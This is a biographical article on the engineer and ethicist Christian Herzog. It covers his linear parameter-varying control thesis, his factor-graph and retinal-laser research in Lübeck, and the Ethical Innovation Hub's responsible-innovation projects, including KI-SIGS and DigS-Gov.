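# Christian Herzog: from control engineering to the Ethical Innovation Hub in Lübeck

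## Training and control research in Hamburg, to 2015

Christian Herzog is a German engineer who works on the ethics of technology, especially artificial intelligence. He heads the Ethical Innovation Hub at the University of Lübeck, a unit that brings ethical and social questions into technology development from the start. Since 2023 he has also been the university's Professor for Ethical, Legal and Social Aspects of Artificial Intelligence. His first field was control engineering, the design of algorithms that measure a system and adjust its inputs to make it behave as intended.

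Herzog published his engineering work under the name Christian Hoffmann. His doctoral thesis and his papers up to about 2016 carry that name, so a search for "Herzog" alone will miss them. The heading of his institute staff page at the University of Lübeck, *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Christian Herzog, né Hoffmann*, gives both names.

### Degrees and dates

Herzog took all three of his engineering degrees at Hamburg University of Technology. He started in October 2005 and finished his B.Sc. in September 2008 and his M.Sc. in mechatronics in March 2011. From April 2011 to April 2015 he was a research associate at the university's Institute of Control Systems, where Herbert Werner supervised him. He had moved to Lübeck by the time he passed the oral examination for the Dr.-Ing., the German engineering doctorate, on 4 December 2015. His thesis came out as a book in 2016.

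Records differ on Herzog's bachelor's subject and the dates of his degrees. The Hub's profile page, University of Lübeck's *Head of the Ethical Innovation Hub*, and the research portal entry, University of Lübeck's *Christian Herzog*, both give the subject as mechatronics in the running text and as General Engineering Science in a table. An alumni profile, TU Hamburg's *Christian Herzog*, lists four degrees and then the years 2011, 2014, 2015 and 2020. Matching the years to the degrees in order would wrongly date his bachelor's degree to 2011 and his master's to 2014, three years into his doctoral post.

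The curriculum vitae at the back of Hoffmann's thesis, *Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Systems of High Complexity* (2016), is the most reliable record of his degrees. He wrote it himself, much closer to the events than the later web profiles, and its months match the exact award dates in the Lübeck portal (30 September 2008, 31 March 2011 and 4 December 2015). It lists the bachelor's degree as "General Engineering Science, Major in Mechatronics", which explains why both labels are in circulation. The 2020 date in the alumni profile belongs to a later master's degree in ethics from the University of Leeds.

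In 2008 Herzog won the university's General Engineering Award and the Prof. Dr.-Ing. Erich Müller Scholarship. In 2012 his thesis on a portable mechanical ventilator won the Nordmetall Foundation's award for the best master's thesis. His earlier student projects dealt with a cooling system for aircraft electronics and flood gates for the Shanghai subway. He completed his doctorate summa cum laude.

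### Feedback control and the trouble with many parameters

A thermostat is a simple feedback controller. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. The engineer has to choose the rule that leads from measurement to action and show that the loop is stable, meaning that it settles after a disturbance instead of swinging ever more wildly. Textbook theory handles this well for linear systems, where doubling the input doubles the response. A robot arm isn't linear, because how hard a motor must work to lift the forearm depends on the position of the upper arm.

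A linear parameter-varying (LPV) system is a way around this. It is a model that is linear at each moment but whose coefficients change with measurable quantities, called scheduling parameters:

x′ = A(p)x + B(p)u

Here x is the list of numbers that describe the system's state (angles and speeds, say), x′ is its rate of change, u is the input, and p holds the scheduling parameters. p can depend on x, which lets a linear-looking equation describe a nonlinear machine. In a robot arm, for example, the parameters are functions of the joint angles.

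Engineers had long done something similar by hand. They designed separate linear controllers for a handful of operating points and blended between them. This often works, but the proof of stability only covers parameters that change slowly, and a system that is stable at every frozen value of p can still go unstable while p is moving. The LPV approach gets a real guarantee from an energy-like quantity, V = xᵀPx. The matrix P is positive definite (P > 0), so V is positive whenever x isn't zero. Take A(p) to include the controller already, with no outside input. Then V changes at the rate

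V′ = xᵀ(A(p)ᵀP + PA(p))x

If one fixed P satisfies A(p)ᵀP + PA(p) < 0 for every allowed p, then V shrinks no matter how p moves or how fast, and x goes to zero. But a stable system may have no such P. The engineer can then let P vary with p, but must know how fast p can change.

Checking every allowed p would mean checking infinitely many conditions. When A depends on p in a straight-line way and each parameter has a lower and an upper bound, checking the corners of the allowed range is enough, because the expression at any point in between is a weighted average of its values at the corners. Three parameters give 2³ = 8 corners, and ten give 1,024. One straight-line model of a three-joint robot arm that Herzog worked with has 16 parameters and therefore 65,536 corners. The designer has to solve the inequalities for all the corners together, and in the simplest version of the method the finished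 controller also stores one set of coefficients per corner.

How much this mattered in practice is visible in a survey that Herzog wrote with his supervisor. Hoffmann and Werner (2015), in *A survey of linear parameter-varying control applications validated by experiments*, collected only designs that someone had tried on hardware or in high-fidelity simulation. They sorted these by application, by the complexity of the model and by design method. There were three families of method:

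- polytopic methods, which check corners as above;
- gridding methods, which check a grid of sample points;
- linear fractional methods, which pull the parameters out of the model into a separate block.

The thesis extends the count, with 85 entries for designs with one or two scheduling parameters and 13 for designs with seven or more. Several of the 13 are work on robot arms by Herzog or his Hamburg colleagues, and none uses gridding. So although the theory was over twenty years old and well developed, people were mostly using it on small problems.

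The obvious fix is to discard parameters, but the stability proof then applies only to the simplified model, not to the real machine. In *Closed-loop stability and performance optimization in LPV control*, Hoffmann, Hashemi and colleagues (2012) proposed designing the controller on the reduced parameters, rewriting it in terms of the original ones, and then testing it with the full model. If the test succeeds, the stability guarantee is restored. They tried the method on a two-joint robot arm and reported a significant gain in performance. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded a project on the general problem from 2013 to 2020. The project page, DFG's *Linear Parameter-Varying Control*, describes the same plan of reducing first and checking later, with experiments on Hamburg's equipment. It lists Hossameldin Abbas, one of Herzog's co-authors, but not Herzog.

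### The thesis, part one: one complicated machine

In the first half of the thesis, Herzog tries to reduce the computation the exact model needs so that it is practical to use, and to find better approximations for cases where it still needs too much.

The equations of motion of an arm have the form "inertia matrix times acceleration equals forces". The usual next step is to multiply both sides by the inverse of the inertia matrix, which turns fairly simple expressions into complicated fractions. Hoffmann instead designs the controller around the original form, which keeps the parameter block small.

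The approximation relies on principal component analysis. If two parameters nearly always rise and fall together, a single number can describe both with little loss. To find such combinations, the engineer samples the parameters across the operating range, arranges the samples in a matrix, and ranks directions by how much the samples vary along them. The top few directions become the new parameters. An earlier version took its samples from recorded motions of the machine, so an unstable machine already needed a controller that could drive it across the whole operating range. The thesis applies the same kind of decomposition directly to the model's coefficients, so it needs no recordings. It also describes how mixing the old parameters to form new ones can make the problem larger in the linear fractional form. Setting the tiny entries of the mixture to zero usually fixes this.

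The other new tool is a two-stage design procedure. Linear fractional methods introduce extra unknown matrices, called multipliers, to stand in for the parameters. Unrestricted multipliers allow a compact controller but require the corner checks again, while restricted ones avoid those checks but make the same parameter appear many times. Herzog used unrestricted multipliers in the first stage and restricted ones in the second, to verify the result. For one version of the robot model, the procedure cut the main matrix inequality from size 11,468 to 348.

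The robot, a Thermo CRS A465 arm with three joints, was simulated on fast trajectories that took it to within ten percent of its permitted limits. Herzog and colleagues had earlier tested a slightly less advanced version of the controller on the real arm. The benchmark was computed torque control, an industry standard that calculates and cancels the arm's nonlinear forces.

| Controller | Average tracking error | Arithmetic operations to compute the controller | Design time |
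|---|---|---|---|
| Computed torque control | 0.066° | 245 | 3.5 s |
| LPV, exact model, standard method | 0.065° | 244,095 | 754.2 s |
| LPV, exact model, two-stage method | 0.047° | 10,407 | 36.7 s |
| LPV, reduced model, two-stage method | 0.027° | 5,679 | 24.1 s |

The new method needs 96% fewer operations and 95% less design time than the standard LPV method, and tracks slightly better. It is also more accurate than computed torque control, but it needs many times more arithmetic, and Hoffmann concedes that some retuning might close part of the gap in accuracy. He also acknowledges that industry already controls rigid arms well. The arm was used to show that the LPV tools could handle a system this complicated.

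In the last row, the approximate model surprisingly gives a better controller than the exact one. The thesis offers two possible reasons. The discarded parameters may have mattered little for control while making the design overcautious, or the smaller problem may be easier to solve numerically. This controller has no proof of stability for the real arm unless a check like the one from 2012 restores it.

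The second machine was a control moment gyroscope, a spinning disc in a set of pivoting frames, where turning one frame pushes on the others. This coupling is so strong that an ordinary linear controller needed a gentler target trajectory to remain stable. The thesis presents the first controllers for this machine designed directly on the exact model with guarantees. The design failed with a single fixed P, so Herzog let P vary with two of the angles and one speed. His improved conditions cut the design time by an average of 89% over four versions of the model, for example from 22.7 minutes to 2.5.

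He then ran the controllers on the real device. The guaranteed one took about 3.5 seconds to bring the first controlled angle up to its target and 2.6 seconds for the second. The best controller from the reduced model took 1.2 and 2.6 seconds. In simulation it had taken 0.8 and 2.1 seconds, but on the hardware the frames disturbed each other more than predicted, and Herzog had to tune it down to keep it stable. The fastest controller therefore had no proof and needed the manual tuning that a proof is meant to make unnecessary. A proof wouldn't have removed the problem entirely, because its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model.

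### The thesis, part two: many machines at once

The second half deals with controlling a whole network of subsystems, such as a fleet of drones, when the links between them may be one-way and may appear or disappear. Treating the fleet as one system is unworkable once it gets large. Hoffmann wanted a design problem about the size of that for a single subsystem, multiplied only by the number of subsystem types.

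The links form a matrix, call it L, that records who receives information from whom. If L is symmetric, or more generally normal (it gives the same product with its transpose in either order), then a suitable change of coordinates makes it diagonal, and the one huge inequality falls apart into small separate ones. One-way links usually spoil this. Herzog's way out was to embed L in a matrix twice the size,

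[ L  −Lᵀ ; Lᵀ  L ]

which is normal whatever L is. The extra rows and columns amount to virtual channels between the subsystems, and the real network is the top left corner.

The test was a simulation with one virtual leader and five quadrotor helicopters, which tilted by up to 40 degrees. Each vehicle broadcast its position without information about which vehicles received it, and the links switched at random every five seconds. For ten seconds the followers stopped tracking the leader and gathered at a meeting point. The performance index, which bounds how strongly disturbances turn into errors (lower is better), was 3.3 for the followers. An earlier published method scored 7.1 on the same problem, and its quadrotors tracked visibly worse.

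This is good evidence that the method is less overcautious than its predecessor, but rather weak evidence of how it would perform in flight, because the simulation held the leader's altitude constant, left out the motors and assumed that a separate controller handled rotation about the vertical axis. The thesis lists experiments as the next step.

### Blue Engineering

Herzog gives social components one sentence in the introduction to his thesis, writing that designers of distributed systems should not dismiss them. He then returns to control theory because, he argues, the lower levels still have enough unsolved problems. He pursued the social side elsewhere. In 2010, as a master's student, he was a founding member of the Blue Engineering group at Hamburg. According to his account in the TU Hamburg profile, students ran events and courses for other students on the social and ecological responsibility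 of engineers. His University of Lübeck profile says he began peer-to-peer teaching on ethics and sustainability in 2011, the year he started his doctoral research. In 2014 he joined the Society on Social Implications of Technology of the IEEE, the international engineering association.

In the alumni interview, Herzog praises the university's family atmosphere and international student body, but says it demanded performance "too one-dimensionally". His example is technical mechanics in the second semester, which very talented fellow students failed or nearly failed. He says a broader idea of performance and a more appreciative culture came only in the higher semesters. Resentment seems an unlikely motive for the criticism, since the university had given him its General Engineering Award.

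## Medical engineering in Lübeck and the move into ethics, 2015–2020

In April 2015 Herzog joined the University of Lübeck's Institute for Electrical Engineering in Medicine (IME), where he holds a tenured post. He went there to work on inference algorithms, which use noisy measurements to estimate quantities that cannot be measured directly. His main collaborator was Philipp Rostalski, at the same institute. Herzog kept publishing as Hoffmann for a while, in one case as late as 2018.

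### Factor graphs and Gaussian messages

A medical assistance system has to clean up measured signals, control a device and let several algorithms communicate. Engineers usually take the methods for these tasks from different fields. In their February 2017 talk *Lineare optimale Regelung und Schätzung mittels Message Passing auf Faktorgraphen*, Hoffmann and Rostalski proposed using factor graphs for all three. A factor graph is a diagram that splits a large probability calculation into small local ones, which exchange results as messages.

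One of the talk's examples has five unknown quantities, whose joint probability is a product of four factors:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = f₁(x₁) · f₂(x₁, x₂, x₃) · f₃(x₃, x₄, x₅) · f₄(x₄)

In the diagram every factor is a box and every variable is a line attached to the boxes that depend on it. Suppose the engineer only wants to know about x₃. The direct way is to sum the whole product over every combination of the other four variables. But x₃ is the only line joining the left half of the diagram to the right half, so the sum splits in two:

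- message from the left: the sum of f₁ · f₂ over x₁ and x₂
- message from the right: the sum of f₃ · f₄ over x₄ and x₅

Multiplying the two messages gives the probability of each value of x₃. If every variable could take ten values, the direct sum would have 100,000 terms, while the two messages together would have only 2,000.

When the variables are continuous, each message is generally a whole curve, which is awkward to store. Gaussian message passing assumes that every curve is a bell curve, so each message is two numbers, a mean and a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Linear factors turn bell curves into bell curves, so the engineer can look up a ready-made rule for each type of box.

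The most important rule combines two independent estimates of the same quantity. Each estimate counts in proportion to one over its variance:

V = 1 / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)

m = V · (m₁/V₁ + m₂/V₂)

If one estimate has mean 10 and variance 4, and another has mean 14 and variance 12, then 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, so the combined variance is 3. The combined mean is 3 · (10/4 + 14/12) = 11. It is closer to 10 because that estimate is three times as precise. The combined estimate is more certain than either estimate alone.

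Another rule is that when quantities are summed, their means and variances add. If the quantity now changes by an amount with mean 1 and variance 2, the estimate becomes mean 12 and variance 5. The combining rule then incorporates a new measurement. Alternating these two rules gives the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a changing state from noisy data. Messages can also travel backwards in time, so that later measurements improve earlier estimates, which engineers call smoothing.

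Herzog and Rostalski used factor graphs so that they could combine algorithms. The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, does not need a factor graph when used alone. *Expectation Maximization as Message Passing* (Dauwels, Eckford and colleagues, 2009) had already rewritten expectation maximization, another classic algorithm, in this form. Expectation maximization alternates between estimating hidden variables and improving the estimates of the model's unknown coefficients. Herzog and Rostalski combined it with the Kalman filter to learn the coefficients of LPV systems, the model class from Herzog's thesis, while the system was running. They also applied the framework to electrical signals from the breathing muscles. Their algorithm detected when a muscle became active by treating it as inactive unless the signal deviated by more than noise could explain.

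Control fits into the same scheme because the formula for a bell curve has the form e^(−cost/2) with a quadratic cost, so finding the most probable sequence of actions is the same as finding the one with the lowest cost. Herzog and Rostalski presented this at a world congress in Toulouse in July 2017. According to the abstract in the Institute for Electrical Engineering in Medicine's *Paper accepted for the 20th IFAC World Congress in Toulouse*, much of the paper recovers classical results. It also outlines some extensions, such as a controller that learns from repeated runs and control signals that are zero most of the time. The paper is mainly an argument for a common language, and a decent one, though such a language doesn't by itself make any controller perform better.

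### What the 2019 letter added

If x follows a bell curve, a nonlinear function of x, such as x², generally doesn't. Petersen, Hoffmann and Rostalski (2019) worked out approximate rules for such cases in *On Approximate Nonlinear Gaussian Message Passing On Factor Graphs*, a conference paper first published in 2018. The engineer picks a few sample points, applies the function to each and fits a new bell curve to the results.

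Suppose x is normally distributed with mean 3 and variance 1. The simplest version of the method uses the points 2 and 4 with equal weight. Squaring them gives 4 and 16, so the estimate for x² has the correct mean, 10, but a variance of 36 instead of 38. Petersen and his co-authors acknowledge that the common sampling rules don't get the variance exactly right even for a square, and that the more accurate ones need more points.

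In the backward direction, the rule corrects x in proportion to how strongly x and the output vary together. In the example the factor is 1/6, so if later evidence moves the estimate of x² from 10 to 13, the estimate of x moves from 3 to 3.5. The rule is valid only if the function is the sole connection between x and its output in the graph.

Both passes, however, use a straight-line approximation that the engineer made around the early estimate, x = 3, and it is only good near that point. The slope of x² is 6 at 3 but 7 at 3.5. Herzog, Petersen and Rostalski (2019), in *Iterative Approximate Nonlinear Inference via Gaussian Message Passing on Factor Graphs*, gave rules that redo the approximation around the latest belief about each variable, which combines the messages from both directions. The engineer can obtain the straight line from sample points, as before, or from derivatives. For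 tracking problems, the rules reproduce a known iterated smoother, which is a useful check that they are correct. The letter then uses them to derive an algorithm that estimates the unknown input to a nonlinear system.

The result is still an approximation, because every message remains a bell curve. *DD-GBP* (2026), a robotics paper on planning for several arms at once, uses the same general technique, re-linearizing its factors around the current beliefs. Many groups work with these methods, so this is not evidence of influence from Lübeck.

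### Controlling a laser by the temperature of the retina

Herzog's most directly medical project concerned laser treatment of the retina, a standard therapy for diseases such as diabetic retinopathy. The laser heats each small spot for about a tenth of a second, which is too short for a doctor to react, so ophthalmologists set the power for the next spots based on the marks left by earlier ones. Too much heat can cause pain, bleeding and damage to the field of vision. There is also evidence that gentler treatment helps patients, but it leaves no visible marks to guide the doctor.

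In *Temperature-controlled laser therapy of the retina via robust adaptive ℋ-control* (2018), Herzog, Thomsen and colleagues proposed an automatic feedback loop in which a controller adjusts the power of the treatment laser to bring the treated spot to a target temperature. Co-author Ralf Brinkmann, the physicist who runs the Medical Laser Center Lübeck, had developed the temperature measurement method with others. A measuring laser fires very short pulses at the spot, and the tissue responds with a tiny pressure wave, which a sensor in a contact lens picks up. The height of the wave gives the temperature.

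The difficulty is that retinas absorb light very unevenly. Pigmentation and thickness vary from spot to spot within one eye, and people also differ in their pigmentation and in how much light their lenses let through. A later paper from Lübeck, Abbas, Kren and colleagues, in *Modeling and Temperature Control of Retinal Laser Therapy*, put numbers on this using 528 recordings from pigs' eyes, the same data that Herzog's group had used. Both groups described the heating of a spot by

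τ · ΔT′ = −ΔT + κ · P

where ΔT is the rise in temperature, ΔT′ its rate of change, P the laser power, κ the eventual warming per milliwatt, and τ a measure of how slowly the spot heats up. Abbas and colleagues found values of κ from 0.33 to 1.86 °C per milliwatt. At a constant 20 milliwatts, then, one spot would eventually warm by about 7 °C and another by 37 °C. τ ranged from 7 to 78 milliseconds.

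Herzog's group designed a robust controller and an adaptive one. The robust controller has fixed settings, chosen to work acceptably over the whole range of spots. The adaptive controller estimates the properties of each spot during the treatment, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, and adjusts itself, which is similar in concept to LPV control. In tests on pigs' eyes outside the body, both controllers achieved consistent irradiation times of 55 milliseconds.

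Abbas and colleagues (2020) credit this work as the first to apply proper control engineering to the problem, since most earlier attempts had relied on empirical rules without real feedback. But they write that the controller ignored the safety limit on laser power, so it could reach the limit and the treatment might have to stop, and that it was slower than the 40 milliseconds or less they considered desirable. They add that Herzog's group ignored measurement noise when fitting the model, which made the range of possible spots look wider than it was and could make a controller overcautious. In 122 experiments, the simpler type of controller that Abbas and colleagues used stayed within a limit of 120 milliwatts and took 32 milliseconds on average.

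Neither set of experiments could show whether patients would benefit, because removed tissue doesn't heal. Herzog was still a co-author when Abbas, Kren and colleagues continued the work in *Toward feedback temperature control for retinal laser treatment* (2019). Von der Burchard, Kren and colleagues later applied the method to live animals in *Real-time temperature-controlled retinal laser irradiation in rabbits* (2024). Brinkmann and Abbas were co-authors of that paper, but Herzog was not.

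Students did much of the 2018 work. Ole Thomsen's bachelor's thesis, which Herzog supervised, won an innovation award from a German society for hospital technology. Thomsen's preliminary paper was runner-up for best paper at a 2018 conference on automation in medicine.

Herzog continued his engineering work after turning to ethics. In 2019 he published a paper with Abbas, Georg Männel and Rostalski on predictive control of LPV systems. In predictive control, a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. In 2021 he and five co-authors published a method for diagnosing faults in the cavities that accelerate electrons in the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser near Hamburg.

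### From teaching ethics to studying it

In his TU Hamburg alumni interview, Herzog traces his change of field first to teaching. He says that after the move to Lübeck he "quickly missed this socio-ethical dimension in my teaching", which he had known from the student group Blue Engineering. He adds that in Lübeck "all doors were open to me" and that his research also changed over time. The dates mostly support his account, though he gave it years later, as a professor of the subject, and people tend to make their careers sound more orderly in hindsight.

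The Ethical Innovation Hub's online profile, *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Christian Herzog*, dates the start of the shift in his research to 2016. He also sat on the ethics forum of Lübeck's Chamber of Commerce and Industry in 2016 and 2017. But his papers and talks from those years include a lot of material on factor graphs, and the clearest early sign of the new direction is a course.

In the winter semester of 2016/17 he taught an elective seminar, "Ethics of Innovative Technologies", in Lübeck's new degree programme in robotics and autonomous systems. The seminar won the university's teaching award, which he received at Lübeck's town hall on 15 November 2017. According to the University of Lübeck's *University Teaching Award 2017*, the nine-member jury called the concept "didactically innovative and conceptually convincing", and the university planned to open the seminar to students of all subjects.

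The same course then won Herzog the Walter Dosch Teaching Award, which goes each semester to the lecturer whose course scores best in student evaluations. He received it for the winter term of 2017/18, according to the Institute for Electrical Engineering in Medicine's *Dr.-Ing. Christian Herzog Receives the Walter-Dosch Teaching Award 2017*. It is easy to confuse with the university's award because both carry the year 2017. Since a jury chose the university's winner based on the course plan, the two prizes together are better evidence of the course's quality than either alone.

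Herzog initiated "Machines and Morals", a public event held on 6 February 2018. Its panel on research, teaching and life in digital times included Robert Habeck, then a Green minister in the state government of Schleswig-Holstein. In the same year Herzog joined the working group on artificial intelligence at the German Institute for Standardization (DIN), which issues the country's technical standards. The author's note in the 2018 laser paper describes him as "strongly interested in engineering ethics".

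He also set out to bring ethics into the research of the Institute for Electrical Engineering in Medicine (IME). The institute has an *Ethical Innovation Lab*, whose web page lists Herzog as the only member. The lab's stated aim is to find and deal with ethical problems at the lowest possible level of implementation, in the design of the algorithm rather than in a review afterwards. Another aim is for engineering students to be able to both explain a technical method and argue about its ethics.

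In July 2019 Herzog helped organise a small symposium on ethical design in medical technology, part of a large biomedical engineering conference in Berlin. He wrote two of its papers with Michael Friebe, a medical technology researcher, and a third with Friebe and four others. The joint papers call for ethics in the design of medical devices and in the training of the engineers who build them. Herzog also contributed alone on the ethical and epistemological challenges of AI in medical systems. That year he also published a paper on the opacity of machine learning in healthcare and presented his concept for the Ethical Innovation Hub.

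From 2018 to 2020, while employed in Lübeck, Herzog took an M.A. in Applied and Professional Ethics at the University of Leeds and passed with distinction. He wrote his dissertation on whether ethics should be formalized. He became head of the Hub in January 2020, before he finished the degree.

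## Leading the Ethical Innovation Hub since 2020

The Hub took shape while Schleswig-Holstein was developing its policy on artificial intelligence. The state held AI conferences in May 2018 and March 2019. Over 250 people from business, research, public administration and civil society attended the second, according to the state government's AI strategy. Herzog's concept paper, *Ethical Innovation Hub* (2019), appeared in the state chancellery's conference volume. The paper's subtitle describes a meeting point for science, business and society on AI innovation.

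Herzog, Rehmann-Sutter and colleagues (2019) wrote the university's ethical guidelines on AI, *Ethische Leitsätze für die Erforschung und Verwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz*. The thirteen authors included Philipp Rostalski and Moreen Heine, who later worked with the Hub on digital public services.

The Hub started in January 2020 and is a joint group of the IME, where Herzog already worked, and the Institute for the History of Medicine and Science Studies. Rostalski directs the IME, and the medical historian Cornelius Borck directs the other institute.

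### Ethics during development

The Hub uses responsible research and innovation, in which researchers anticipate a technology's social effects and involve the people affected during development. A review of the finished product comes too late for most changes. If a diagnostic device turns out to work badly on dark skin, for example, the company can add a warning or collect new data and start again, but either is worse than noticing the problem when choosing the data.

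The Ethical Innovation Hub's *Why Ethics of Innovation?* applies this to the process of innovating as well as the product, so it also matters who has a say in the design. The University of Lübeck's *Ethical Innovation Hub* adds the more ambitious idea that ethical considerations should prompt innovation.

*Tailoring responsible research and innovation to the translational context* (Blank, Mason and colleagues, 2024) collects several well-known problems with the approach from the literature. Openness conflicts with trade secrets, and shared responsibility can leave it unclear who has to do what. Companies often see the approach as a burden, partly because its methods come mainly from publicly funded projects. An ethicist who joins a development team also has to work closely with the engineers to understand the product, but may then start to share the project's goals and stop asking whether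 the project is a good idea.

### KI-SIGS and the argument against checklists

The Hub's main test of the method was KI-SIGS, a German acronym for "AI spaces for intelligent health systems". The German economics ministry gave the consortium about €11 million, according to *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap* (Herzog and Blank, 2024). The consortium had nine projects, which aimed to turn AI research into medical products, and four shared platforms, for collaboration, technology, regulation and responsible innovation. The Hub ran the responsible innovation platform. Its share was less than 2% of the funding, or €200,000 according to the Ethical Innovation Hub's *KI-SIGS*. The team was Herzog and Sabrina Blank, who published as Sabrina Breyer until 2022.

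*Towards trustworthy medical AI ecosystems* (Herzog, Blank and Stahl, 2024) describes three levels of support that the platform offered projects, all of them optional. At the strategic level, the platform helped a project plan its ethical work. At the operative level, an ethicist could join a team to work on a specific problem such as biased data. The platform also provided tools that developers could use on their own, including a primer on ethical issues.

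Herzog and Blank drew a more general argument from this work. The "principles-to-practice gap" is the common complaint that principles such as fairness or transparency don't tell a developer what to build. Jonathan Hankins of the Bassetti Foundation, in a review of recent articles on AI, identifies three popular narratives about the gap that they reject:

- developers should deal with ethical issues to avoid a loss of trust;
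- what developers need is actionable solutions;
- a company can outsource its ethics to experts.

Trust is only worth having if someone deserves it. Herzog and colleagues distinguish two accounts of trust. On the rational-choice account, trusting is a calculation that something will perform as expected. On the motivation-attributing account, the person who trusts also believes that the other party has adopted their goals, as a patient hopes a doctor has. Software has no motives, so this second kind of trust can only apply to the people who build, regulate and use it. A campaign to make patients more trusting would be misguided if those people hadn't earned that trust. Arne Sonar, another researcher at the Hub, also wrote with Herzog on trust in technology.

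Fairness shows why clear rules are hard to come by. Suppose a test catches 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 100 people are sick, so the test flags 80 of them and 90 healthy people, and a positive result is right 47% of the time. In the second group, 300 are sick, so the test flags 240 of them and 70 healthy people, and a positive result is right 77% of the time. The error rates are equal, but a positive result is much less reliable in the first group. Adjusting the test to make positive results equally reliable would make the error rates unequal. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters for this disease and these patients, because a checklist item such as "be fair" doesn't specify it.

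Outsourcing the decision to a consultant creates a different problem, because developers go on making dozens of small design choices with ethical consequences after the consultant leaves. Herzog and Blank think relying on either a rulebook or a hired expert tends to reduce ethics to a "simple reconfiguration of technical implementation". They want developers to treat ethical reflection as part of their profession.

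They propose platforms, run by the wider network of companies, hospitals and universities, where people work out what a principle means in a particular setting. The discussion should include people with first-hand knowledge ("epistemic privilege"), such as patients who live with the disease. The platforms would also keep a shared stock of methods and past solutions.

The label "ethics as a service" can cause confusion because Herzog and Blank use it for the narratives they criticise, while Jessica Morley and colleagues had used it for a scheme that spreads responsibility across an independent ethics board, a jointly written code and the companies themselves. Herzog, Blank and Stahl call that scheme promising, but they would give auditing to a body entirely outside the network rather than to the ethics board, as Morley's group proposed.

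The obvious objection is that developers need rules they can act on, since vague principles make it easy to do nothing. A small company with a deadline can't hold an open-ended discussion about justice, and an outsider can check much more easily whether it followed a rule than whether it reflected properly.

Herzog and Blank accept that developers need help, which the platforms are meant to provide. Herzog and colleagues add, drawing on work by Morley's group, that existing tools often diagnose a problem without offering a remedy, and that a compliance test doesn't create a habit of responsible work. They hold that "ethics is not a check-list", but they don't object to concrete guidance. Their platform supervised a survey of technical solutions to ethical and regulatory problems in medical machine learning.

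This is a good reply to anyone who thinks rules are enough, but a weaker one to someone who wants rules as a minimum, because a voluntary process depends on goodwill, and the companies with the least goodwill most need checking. It is probably sensible to have both rules and a voluntary process, and the argument for platforms doesn't rule that out.

### A worked case: exercise games for older adults

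One of the nine KI-SIGS projects was developing an "exergame", a computer game that gets people to exercise. The intended users were mainly aged 55 to 67. Virtual and robotic agents would coach them, using software that detects their movements and corrects mistakes. The partners were the universities of Hamburg and Bremen, the companies SZENARIS and apoQlar, and a Hamburg hospital.

Blank and colleagues describe how an ethicist worked with this team, joined at some stages by a second ethicist from outside it. The paper doesn't name either, but the descriptions fit Blank and Herzog. They followed the "responsibility-by-design" standard, a European guideline for planning responsible innovation in companies, and cut it down to suit a single project. The team met for three online workshops totaling four and a half hours.

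The first workshop lasted an hour and used the Ethics Canvas, a sheet with headings such as "behaviour" and "product failure". Participants wrote down their own concerns for 20 minutes, so that nobody could dominate, then shared them and voted for the two most critical under each heading. The top concern, with eight votes, was that the system could misjudge a movement and injure someone with its correction. Privacy got six votes. Two concerns got five each: algorithmic bias, for example if users looked different from the people in the training data, and people spending even more time indoors.

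Several concerns were about physiotherapists, whose job might shift from treating patients to explaining a machine. Participants also worried that people would come to believe technology is better at judging correct movement. A general checklist for AI might well have missed these points. Blank and her co-authors note that some key risks in AI projects are not specific to AI.

Between workshops, the ethicist sorted the results and compared them with the research literature. The team had already thought of at least the most critical known problems with exercise games. In the second workshop, it wrote a joint vision and listed milestones, drivers and challenges. In the third, it matched risks with actions and placed them on a roadmap to market launch. Some actions were feasible during the project, while others would only matter if the game went on sale.

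The paper is frank about what went wrong:

- The ethicists joined about a year late, because of delays in hiring and negotiations with other projects. Issues that could have challenged the whole project therefore got no attention.
- The vision covered only the well-being of users and left out the physiotherapists, even though the first workshop had discussed them at length.
- Time was short, so agreement often just meant that nobody objected.
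- No patients or physiotherapists took part, so most of the social effects on the list are hypothetical.
- The team had not carried out two of the standard's six steps, trying out actions with stakeholders and checking the roadmap's impact.

The study is decent evidence that a technical team can produce a thoughtful list of risks in about an afternoon of meetings. It provides little evidence about whether the game improved, because nobody had yet measured that and the people who ran the process also judged it. Because the ethics work started late, the study also didn't really test the Hub's central idea of bringing in ethics from the beginning.

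The team addressed the dilemma of closeness by dividing the work between two ethicists. One worked with the engineers and ran the workshops, while the other could criticise more freely without spoiling the mood. This is sensible, but the second ethicist belonged to the same consortium, and Blank and her co-authors acknowledge that nobody had examined what conflicts this might cause.

The platform as a whole had similar difficulties. Herzog and colleagues report that the consortium's project leaders set its values from the top down, and that the platform lacked the resources for planned research on what patients and physicians wanted. They call the incentives to use the platform's services "gravely underdeveloped". A successor network, KI-Med, had to rely on scattered funding. Herzog and colleagues leave out existential risks from autonomous AI, which they think deserve a separate article.

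### Public administration, systems engineering and start-ups

DigS-Gov, which began in September 2020, took the same approach to public services. It concerned "digital sovereignty", meaning here people's ability to handle their own data competently. The idea was that a town hall can teach this better than a company with something to sell. The federal research ministry provided about €750,000 over three years, according to MACH AG, a software company that took part. The Hub received €180,000 of this, according to the Ethical Innovation Hub's *DigS-Gov*. The other partners were the City of Lübeck, the association Nucleon and the university's Institute for Multimedia and Interactive Systems, which coordinated the project through Heine's professorship for e-government and open data.

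The project produced working demonstrators. Its final report, the University of Lübeck's *DigS-Gov Digitale Souveränität durch E-Government*, offers the prototypes as open-source software that any municipality can use free of charge. DigS-Gov therefore has the most tangible result of the Hub's projects, although there is no guarantee that municipalities will adopt the software.

Robin Preiß and Daniela Zetti worked on the research side. Zetti and Herzog asked in a 2022 conference paper whether digital sovereignty is a suitable guide for e-government. Preiß wrote with Heine, Herzog and Daniel Wessel about making data sharing transparent when parents deal with the authorities after a birth. A 2024 conference talk by Preiß, Blank, Herzog and Anne Koppenburger was about the contrasting demands of citizens and administrative staff, according to the Ethical Innovation Hub's *Ethical Innovation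 Letter 1/2024* (2024).

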